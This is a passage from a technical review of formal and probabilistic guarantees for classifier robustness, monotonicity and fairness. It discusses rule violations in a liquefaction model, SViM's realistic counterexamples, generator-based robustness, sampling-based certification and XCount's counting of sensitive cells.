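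Kumar then wrote four rules based on engineering knowledge and used a logic solver to search the whole range of inputs for violations. The solver found violations of all four, taking less than a second for each rule.

| Rule | A violation by the XGBoost model |
|---|---|
| No spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 m | At 5.001 m, it predicts spreading with 52% probability |
| Stronger shaking never lowers the risk | Raising the acceleration from 0.42 g to 0.52 g lowers the score by 0.15 |
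| No spreading more than 2.5 km from an open edge if the acceleration is below 0.35 g | At 2.501 km and 0.33 g, it predicts spreading with 54% probability |
| The same, but only on ground with a slope below 0.1% | At 2.501 km, 0.33 g and a slope of 0.05%, it predicts spreading with 54% probability |

Kumar attributes such errors to sparse data. Only four training sites are both more than 2.5 km from an open edge and below 0.35 g, and none of them spread. This case fits well with the premise that training leaves behaviour unconstrained where data are absent. But Kumar regards the violations as faults, because engineers particularly need reliable predictions where past observations are few.

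Some violations are more serious than others. The one in the distance rule occupies a strip from 2.500 to 2.505 km, on almost flat ground. To show how hard it is to find by testing, Kumar evaluated the model on a regular grid of 1.6 billion inputs and found no violation, while the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. This comparison somewhat overstates the solver's advantage, because the grid contains only 200 distances, about 16.5 m apart, and none falls in the 5 m strip. The same number of random inputs might well have hit it.

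The strip is also a harmless violation. It covers less than a millionth of the range of inputs, and the rule would have held there if an engineer had set the limit at 2.51 km instead of 2.5 km. Kumar describes the limits as specific to Christchurch, not as physical constants, so a difference of five metres has no engineering significance.

The groundwater violation is harder to dismiss. With groundwater at 5.65 m, the model predicts spreading at one possible site with 91% probability. The rule also fails at every half-metre limit from 3 to 6 m, so the failure does not depend on Kumar's choice of limit. SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features, ranks groundwater last of the four at this site, so an engineer who relied on it would have little reason to suspect a problem.

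The shaking rule fails even more widely. Kumar varied only the acceleration for each of 120 combinations of the other three features. In all 120 cases, the risk predicted by the unconstrained XGBoost models fell somewhere as the acceleration increased. A violation this common does not fit the view that a useful classifier breaks the rule only in regions without data.

Kumar also trained explainable boosting machines, which add up contributions from single features and pairs of features. Forcing such a model to satisfy the shaking rule lowered its test accuracy from 80.1% to 70.5%. If the violations had occurred only where there were no data, the repair would have barely changed accuracy on a test set from the same data. The model's classifications of real sites evidently depended on the forbidden pattern.

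This may be because all the data come from a single earthquake. The strength of shaking then depends on location, and may stand in for soil conditions that the four features leave out. If so, the model that breaks the rule is better for predicting Christchurch in 2011 but may be worse for the next earthquake. An evaluation weighted by the Christchurch data would favour this model because it uses a local link between shaking and soil, which makes it risky to use elsewhere.

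The study also shows how much pursuing full compliance can reduce accuracy. Kumar's most constrained model satisfied three of the four rules at an accuracy of 67.2%, but still failed the groundwater rule, with a probability of 50.3% at a depth of 5.003 m. None of the 33 models both exceeded 80% accuracy and satisfied all the rules. A developer who accepted only a perfect result would have rejected all of them, including the model whose remaining known violation was a probability 0.3 percentage points too high.

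### Stability far from the data

A classifier can be stable even where it has no training data. The one-feature classifier with the score 0.932x − 0.647 was trained on inputs between 0 and 1. At x = 1,000, its score is about 931, and no change smaller than 999 can alter the label. A verifier would correctly prove that the classifier is stable there, but the proof is no reason to believe the label, because nothing in the training data resembles the input.

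Franco, Lorenz and colleagues, in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, extend this point to ReLU networks. They prove that robustness certificates are valid for inputs sufficiently far from the training distribution. Roughly, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear in each of them.
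2. An input that moves away from the data in a fixed direction eventually stays in one region.
3. If one class's score grows faster than the others in that region, its lead grows without limit.
4. A permitted change of fixed size can reduce the lead by only a fixed amount, so far enough out it cannot change the label.

Trees behave similarly. Beyond its outermost thresholds, a tree always gives the same label, so the example tree is stable at (1,000, 1,000).

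The premise about training therefore needs correcting. A classifier's behaviour is arbitrary where there are no data, but it may still be stable there. Violations of stability occur near the boundaries between labels, and many are in empty regions because a boundary between two clusters has to pass through the space separating them.

This result also weakens the case for global stability, because a proof that covers inputs far from the data adds little protection if the labels there are meaningless.

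Stability is a more useful sign of correctness on inputs like the training data. Franco and colleagues trained networks on ten classes of traffic signs and accepted a prediction only if a verifier could prove it stable. In their rounded example, the share of images with a correct accepted label fell from 90% to 80%, but the share with a wrong accepted label fell from 8% to 2%, so a few stable labels were still wrong.

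Franco and colleagues found that certificates were a poor sign of whether an image resembled the training data, and were worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs than standard methods designed for that purpose. This matters for classifiers that abstain near a boundary. Even if a well-trained network abstains only on unfamiliar inputs, as Leino and colleagues hope, it can still classify an unfamiliar input without abstaining if that input is far from every boundary. Abstaining outside the stable region has the same limitation.

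### Where the argument holds

The argument succeeds completely against the requirement that small changes never alter any label, wherever the impossibility proof applies. Every classifier the proof covers must violate that requirement, so we learn nothing about a particular classifier by finding a violation.

How strongly this objection applies to feature-subset stability depends on who controls the features in F. A tolerance of zero wastes information if nobody manipulates those features, but ignoring them may be the safest choice if attackers can set them freely. The objection applies less to the high-confidence property, because that property restricts only confident detections.

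The argument is weakest against monotonicity when the required direction always holds in reality. If more followers always cost a spammer more money, a detector that treats an account as less suspicious when it loses followers is wrong wherever it does so. But if the direction is only a tendency, as when some added code does indicate a harmless app, the requirement can rule out correct classifications on common inputs. We can then use the data distribution to measure how much the requirement reduces accuracy.

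The threat matters as much as the property:

| Situation | What determines the risk | Does the argument hold? |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker, and the data stay the same | How often violating inputs occur | Yes, unless even very rare failures are unacceptable |
| An attacker alters typical inputs | How often the starting inputs are unstable | Yes, if the test data represent those inputs |
| The data shift | Whether the new data reach a violation | Only for shifts within a known margin |
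| An attacker also chooses the starting input | Whether the attacker can build an input that violates the property | Only for violations that involve impossible inputs |

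## Bringing the data distribution back into the guarantee

A developer can make a global property depend on the data in two ways. The first keeps "for all" but applies it only to realistic inputs, so a single realistic violation still makes the property false. The second replaces "for all" with a number, such as the probability that a new input is unstable, and accepts a few violations. Resilience combines the two by reporting the share of test inputs for which the classifier is stable throughout the input's neighbourhood.

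### Searching for realistic counterexamples

A verifier that searches the whole feature space does not favor realistic counterexamples. Varshney and colleagues illustrate this with an ensemble trained on MNIST. In one counterexample pair, both images are meaningless blobs, which the ensemble labels 3 and 8. This proves that the ensemble is sensitive, but nobody would submit either image. In a more useful pair, both images look like a 3 and they differ in only 20 pixels, but the ensemble labels one 3 and the other 8.

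To find pairs of the useful kind, their tool SViM gives each pair a utility, which estimates how likely its inputs are:

1. The ensemble's thresholds on a feature divide the range of that feature into intervals.
2. For each interval, SViM calculates the share of training inputs with a value in it.
3. The likelihood of an input is the product of these shares over all its features.
4. The utility of a pair is the product of its two likelihoods.

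The integer program then searches for the counterexample pair with the highest utility. Its objective has to be a sum, so it adds the logarithms of the shares.

Multiplying the shares is correct only if the features are independent. In the two-cluster data from the previous section, they are not: x₂ is between 7 and 9 in the left cluster but between 2 and 5 in the right one. The thresholds of the example tree divide the feature space into six cells:

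| x₁ | x₂ | Estimated likelihood | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 10 | at most 5 | 25% | 0% |
| at most 10 | above 5, at most 8 | 12.5% | 25% |
| at most 10 | above 8 | 12.5% | 25% |
| above 10 | at most 5 | 25% | 50% |
| above 10 | above 5, at most 8 | 12.5% | 0% |
| above 10 | above 8 | 12.5% | 0% |

Half of the inputs have x₁ at most 10, and half have x₂ at most 5, so the estimate for the cell where both are true is 25%, but no inputs fall in that cell. Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that the utility works less well when features depend strongly on each other.

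### Boxes without data

SViM therefore also looks for combinations of feature values that never occur in the training data. It represents these as empty boxes, each of which restricts up to three features to intervals and contains no training input. A constraint solver finds up to 1,500 boxes, one at a time, prioritizing large ones. SViM then excludes them from the search for counterexamples.

In the two-cluster data, two boxes cover all the empty cells. One has x₁ ≤ 10 and x₂ ≤ 5, and the other has x₁ > 10 and x₂ > 5. As in the earlier encoding of the example tree, let p₁ be 1 if x₁ ≤ 10 and 0 otherwise, and let p₂ be 1 if x₂ ≤ 5 and 0 otherwise. Excluding the boxes adds the constraints p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1 and p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1, so p₁ + p₂ = 1.

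Suppose that both inputs of a pair must satisfy this equation and only x₁ may change. Then p₂ is the same for both inputs, so p₁ must be the same too. x₁ therefore cannot cross its only threshold, and no counterexample exists. There is also no counterexample if only x₂ may change. Yet the tree is sensitive to each of these features on the full feature space.

The result is still a "for all" statement, but it covers only pairs outside the boxes, so it is weaker than a proof of stability. It also relies on few future inputs falling in the boxes. If a box will contain one in every thousand future inputs, a training set of 1,000 inputs still has a 37% chance of having none in it. The solver considers a huge number of boxes and keeps the empty ones, so some may be empty by chance. The data can also shift. If the right cluster rises by 3, half of all inputs fall in the box with x₁ > 10 and x₂ >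 5.

Maximizing the utility does not rule out any counterexamples, so a search that uses only the utility and finds none still proves that the ensemble is not sensitive. Varshney and colleagues mention that a developer could also set a minimum utility, which would exclude unlikely pairs. A suitable minimum is hard to choose because the product shrinks as the number of features grows. For example, if each of an image's 784 pixels is in an interval that contains 90% of the training values, the image's likelihood is 0.9⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻³⁶.

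### How close the counterexamples came to the data

Varshney and colleagues compared four versions of the search on two-class ensembles. For each counterexample, they measured the distance between the region of inputs that reach the same leaves and the nearest training input.

| Search | Mean distance from the data |
|---|---|
| Without data | 0.57 |
| Empty boxes excluded | 0.31 |
| Highest utility | 0.26 |
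| Both | 0.17 |

Each method's counterexample was closer to the data than the ordinary search's in about 86% of cases and further away in about 12%.

The reported run times for SViM are for the sensitivity search in general, so it is unclear how much extra time finding realistic pairs takes. It probably takes longer, because the utility replaces the objective that made the ordinary search faster, and the solver has to find the best pair instead of any pair.

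The distances leave out the features in F, so they measure only how realistic the unchanged features are. For example, when only sex could change, the ordinary search on the ensemble trained on the Adult income data found an unpaid worker aged 86 who worked 99 hours a week, at a distance of 0.99. The search that took the data into account found a self-employed 46-year-old who worked 50 hours a week, at a distance of 0.11.

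The 46-year-old is far more plausible, but the record is still inconsistent. It combines a doctorate with education code 13, which corresponds to a bachelor's degree in the nearest training record. It also lists the person as a husband, and this has to stay the same when the sex changes, so one of the two people is a female husband.

### Does the altered input have to be realistic?

The utility multiplies the likelihoods of both inputs, so it favours pairs in which both are realistic. This requirement is wrong for some purposes.

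The example tree labels (4, 7.5) as −1 and (14, 7.5) as +1. These inputs differ only in x₁. Only (4, 7.5) is in the two-cluster data, because no input in that data with x₁ above 10 has x₂ above 5. A search that requires both inputs to be realistic therefore ignores this pair.

Suppose −1 means "malicious" and an attacker can set x₁ to any value. The attacker can then turn (4, 7.5), a typical malicious input, into (14, 7.5), which the tree labels "benign". Ignoring the pair would hide this weakness, which affects a quarter of all inputs.

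If +1 means "malicious" instead, the attacker would have to start from (14, 7.5), which does not occur. The malicious inputs that do occur have x₂ at most 5, where changing x₁ has no effect. The starting input of an attack should therefore be realistic, while the altered input only has to be possible. A developer could adapt SViM by applying the utility and the empty boxes only to the starting input.

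Both inputs should be realistic if the pair represents natural variation, such as two similar patients, because the classifier will receive both without anyone's interference. A fairness check needs another rule. In the Adult example, it tests whether the model would treat the same record differently if the sex changed. Requiring both people to be realistic would rule out almost every pair with a husband or a wife, including pairs in which changing the sex changes the decision.

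### Constraints from domain knowledge

The previous section's rule that a Twitter account cannot have more distinct links than links excludes impossible inputs without using data. In SViM's integer program, such a rule can take the same form as an empty box. For example, if the ensemble tests whether an account has at most 2 links and whether it has at most 3 distinct links, one extra constraint can forbid inputs with at most 2 links but more than 3 distinct links.

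Unlike the empty boxes, such rules exclude only impossible inputs. An unpaid 86-year-old who works 99 hours a week is very unlikely but breaks no rule. For images, nobody has a list of rules that separates digits from blobs.

### Generative models

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proposed replacing such rules with a generative model. This is a neural network that turns a list of random numbers, called noise, into a realistic image. They use a separate generator G_c for each digit c and pass its images to the classifier C. The classifier is (ε, δ)-robust if the following holds for every digit c:

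with probability at least 1 − δ over the noise z, C(G_c(z′)) = c for every z′ within ε of z

This definition covers only images that the generators can produce, and it allows such an image to fail with probability up to δ. It also requires the classifier to give the correct label, which is known because each generator produces only one digit. All images from one generator should therefore get the same label, so no decision boundary has to pass between them and the impossibility proof does not apply.

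The property permits changes to the generator's input noise instead of the pixels. A small change to the noise usually turns an 8 into a slightly different 8, although nothing guarantees that the two images are close. The property does not cover images that no generator would produce, which an attacker can create by editing individual pixels.

A developer can estimate the probability by drawing random noise many times and checking local robustness around each draw. With 10,000 draws, the estimate is accurate to about one percentage point. In 2019, one check took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes, and at one minute each, 10,000 checks take about a week. Fijalkow and Gupta therefore searched only for violations, which are pairs of close noise values whose images get different labels. Their attacks found such pairs in less than a minute.

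An imperfect generator limits the guarantee partly because it may produce images that are not digits. Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated images to five people, who correctly identified 96. The other four were unrecognisable or misread. A classifier could therefore fail on about 4% of the generated images without misclassifying any real digit, so the test cannot confirm a failure rate much lower than that.

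A generator may also leave out images that occur in use. One small classifier labelled 99.79% of the MNIST test set correctly and 98.89% of the images from generators trained on the standard data. When Fijalkow and Gupta trained the generators on digits they had rotated, sheared and shifted, the classifier labelled 92.82% of the generated images correctly. A guarantee based on the standard generators would not have covered many of these failures. Two sets of generators trained in the same way on separate collections of digits gave similar results, which suggests the choice of training data matters more than chance.

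### Bounding the probability of an unstable input

A guarantee about probability does not need a description of realistic inputs if the developer can sample them. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, start from the confidence-based property of Athavale and colleagues: if the classifier's confidence at an input is at least κ, no change smaller than ρ alters the label. They allow a small share of confident inputs to violate it:

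Pr(distance to the nearest label change < ρ, given that confidence ≥ κ) < b

where b is the chosen bound, such as 1%.

The method needs a local oracle, a program that takes an input and returns the distance to the nearest input with a different label. It then uses only two numbers for each sampled input, this distance and the classifier's confidence. If we plot distance horizontally and confidence vertically, the violations for a given ρ and κ are the points with distance less than ρ and confidence at least κ, which lie in the upper-left corner of the plot.

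If we fix ρ and κ before sampling, we can reuse the previous section's calculation for 300 stable inputs. To show that the corner has a probability below ε = 0.0001, with a 0.5% risk of error, we need about 53,000 inputs without a violation.

In practice, a developer wants to look at the sample first and then choose the best ρ for each κ. This requires a sample that contains at least one point from every corner with a probability of at least ε. Such a sample is called an ε-net. The proof that a large enough sample is probably an ε-net goes as follows:

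1. Suppose a sample of s inputs misses some corner with a probability of at least ε. We draw another sample of the same size. On average, it has at least sε points in that corner, and it has at least sε/2 with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−sε/8).
2. We pool the 2s inputs and imagine that chance decided which half each belongs to. If a corner contains at least sε/2 of the pooled points, the probability that they are all in the new sample is at most 2^(−sε/2), as if a coin had landed the same way sε/2 times.
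3. There are infinitely many corners, but only the position of ρ among the 2s distances and the position of κ among the 2s confidences matter. The corners therefore pick out at most (2s)² different non-empty groups of points.
4. Combining these steps, the probability that the original sample misses any such corner is at most (2s)² · 2^(−sε/2) / (1 − e^(−sε/8)).

For ε = 0.0001, this probability is at most 0.5% once s reaches 989,534, almost 19 times as many inputs as for a fixed ρ and κ. The formula does not depend on the number of features, the number of classes or the size of the network, so the same sample size works for any classifier.

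The ε-net bounds the probability that an input is both confident and unstable. The share of confident inputs that are unstable is this probability divided by the probability that an input is confident. If hardly any inputs reach confidence κ, this share can be large even when ε is tiny. Blohm and colleagues therefore limit the guarantee to values of κ that at least a fraction p_min of inputs reach, which gives the final bound b = ε/p_min. They use the same sample to check which values of κ qualify. This check also fails with a probability of at most 0.5%, so the whole guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99%.

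| ε | p_min | Bound on the unstable share of confident inputs | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1% | 1% | 989,534 |
| 0.0025 | 5% | 5% | 31,635 |

For each permitted κ, the developer sets ρ to the smallest distance among the sampled inputs with at least that confidence. For example, suppose a sample has three inputs with confidences of 70%, 80% and 90% and distances of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.04. For κ = 75%, ρ is 0.04. With a sample of the required size, the developer could conclude that fewer than 1% of inputs with a confidence of at least 75% change label within that distance.

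### What the oracle has to supply

The theorem holds for whatever distance the oracle returns. To draw a conclusion about the real distance to a label change, the developer needs an oracle that never overestimates it.

An exact verifier meets this condition but is slow, so Blohm and colleagues used two faster oracles. One runs the PGD attack and returns the distance to the first label change it finds. This distance can be too large because a closer label change may exist. The resulting guarantee limits how often this attack would succeed, but a better attack might succeed more often. The other oracle uses the verifier auto_LiRPA to find the largest distance at which it can prove stability. This distance may be too small, which makes the guarantee weaker but still true, as long as the verifier has no errors.

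With PGD, the larger sample took 39 minutes on an image classifier with about 9.5 million parameters, and about five hours on a network of the same kind that had been trained to resist attacks. With auto_LiRPA, the smaller sample took about four hours on a network with 1.7 million parameters. These networks are far larger than any in the TwoSafe experiments, but TwoSafe's proofs hold without exception.

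### Sampling from the wrong distribution

Blohm and colleagues tested the guarantees on unseen images in 230 runs with 40 networks. In 19 runs, the test images were inconsistent with the guarantee. If the theorem's conditions had held, only about 1% of the guarantees should have been false, or two or three runs. Blohm and colleagues suspect that unusual splits of the data caused many of the inconsistencies. Without those splits, 5 of 180 runs were inconsistent, or 2.8%.

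The test is imprecise, so some of the 19 guarantees may have been true. If only 1% of the 10,000 test images reach a certain confidence, two unstable images among those 100 are enough to exceed the 1% bound.

The samples also did not meet the theorem's main condition, that they are independent draws from the data distribution. Nobody had almost a million unused images, so Blohm and colleagues made more by adding random noise to the images they had. They prove a version of the theorem for such cases. If the sampled distribution and the real one never differ by more than Λ in the probability of any event, the bound becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). For the larger sample, this gives:

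| Λ | Bound on the unstable share of confident inputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 12.2% |
| 0.5% | 102%, so no guarantee |

Even a tiny difference between the distributions removes most of the guarantee. Noisy images are usually easy to tell apart from clean ones, so Λ is probably close to 1 in these experiments. If so, the theorem guarantees nothing about real images, and the 211 consistent runs are only empirical evidence that the method works.

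### Violations too rare to sample

Even a perfect sample from the right distribution usually misses very rare violations. If a share q of inputs are violations, a sample of s independent inputs contains none with probability (1 − q)ˢ. For the two sample sizes above, the probabilities are:

| Share of inputs that are violations | 31,635 inputs | 989,534 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.2% | almost 0 |
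| 1 in 100,000 | 72.9% | 0.005% |
| 1 in a million | 96.9% | 37.2% |
| 1 in ten million | 99.7% | 90.6% |

A violation that affects one input in a million therefore has a better than one in three chance of not appearing in the larger sample. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows up to 1% of confident inputs to be unstable.

Larger samples soon become impractical. To have a 99% chance of including a violation that affects one input in a million, a developer needs about 4.6 million inputs and has to run the oracle on each. For one input in a billion, the developer needs about 4.6 billion. A search over the whole feature space avoids this problem because its chance of finding a violation does not depend on how often such inputs occur.

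### Counting sensitive regions

Naik and colleagues also replace "for all" with a number, but theirs does not use the data. Their program XCount counts the sensitive cells among those formed by an ensemble's thresholds. A cell is sensitive if there is another cell that

- gives the same results in all tests on features outside F,
- gives different results in at most d tests on features in F, and
- has a score that differs by more than a gap G.

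With d = 1, only one feature in F may cross a threshold, and it may cross only one threshold. In the example tree, with F = {x₂} and G = 1, four of the six cells are sensitive when d = 1. All six are sensitive when d = 2, because x₂ can then cross both of its thresholds at once.

XCount examines each pair of settings for the tests on F separately. For each pair, it builds a compact graph of the remaining tests and uses it to count the cells where the gap is large enough. Several pairs can cover the same sensitive cell, so adding these counts would count some cells more than once. XCount therefore keeps a random sample of the sensitive cells found so far. For each new pair, it removes every cell the pair covers from the sample, then adds a fresh random selection of all the cells it covers. Each sensitive cell then has the same expected number of appearances in the sample, so XCount can estimate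 the total from the sample's size.

XCount's guarantee about the error of its estimate concerns only these random choices, so it doesn't depend on which inputs the classifier receives. In the experiments, 99% of the estimates that Naik and colleagues could compare with an exact count were within 10% of that count.

A share of cells can be very different from a share of inputs. The table compares them for the example tree with d = 1:

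| Feature that may change | Sensitive share of the cells | Share of the two-cluster data in those cells | Share after the right cluster rises by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 33% | 25% | 75% |
| x₂ | 67% | 25% | 75% |

The count is twice as high for x₂ as for x₁, but the share of the data in sensitive cells is the same for both. When the data shift, this share triples and the count does not change.

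The count can change even when the classifier's outputs do not. Suppose we add another tree that tests whether x₂ is at most 7 but adds 0 to the score either way. Every input keeps its score, but the new threshold splits two of the cells. For x₁, the count rises from 2 of 6 cells to 4 of 8.

Naik and colleagues avoid this problem when they compare models trained with different penalties for complexity. They divide the feature space at the combined thresholds of all the models, so every model has the same cells. Larger penalties generally led to fewer sensitive cells, with little effect on accuracy. The count works well for such comparisons, but not for another use they suggest, in which a regulator requires a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. The count fails there because that 1% of the cells could contain all the applicants or none of them.

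A developer could turn the count into a probability by weighting each cell by its share of the data. But an ensemble with 40 thresholds on each of ten features has 41¹⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁶, so almost all contain no data. Estimating the weights one feature at a time would give weight to empty cells, but it again assumes that the features are independent.

### What each guarantee depends on

| Guarantee | What it assumes | What breaks it |
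|---|---|---|
| No counterexample outside the empty boxes (Varshney and colleagues) | Inputs stay out of the boxes | New data in a box, or an attacker who moves an input into one |
| No counterexample among possible inputs | The rules that define "possible" are correct | A rule that excludes an input that can occur |
| Robustness on generated images (Fijalkow and Gupta) | The generators produce the same range of images as real use | Kinds of real image that the generators leave out, or changes to single pixels |
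| Few confident inputs are unstable (Blohm and colleagues) | Independent samples from the distribution met in use, and an oracle that never overestimates distances | A shift in the data, or an attacker who searches for a rare unstable input |
| Few cells are sensitive (Naik and colleagues) | Nothing about the data | Reading the share of cells as a share of inputs |
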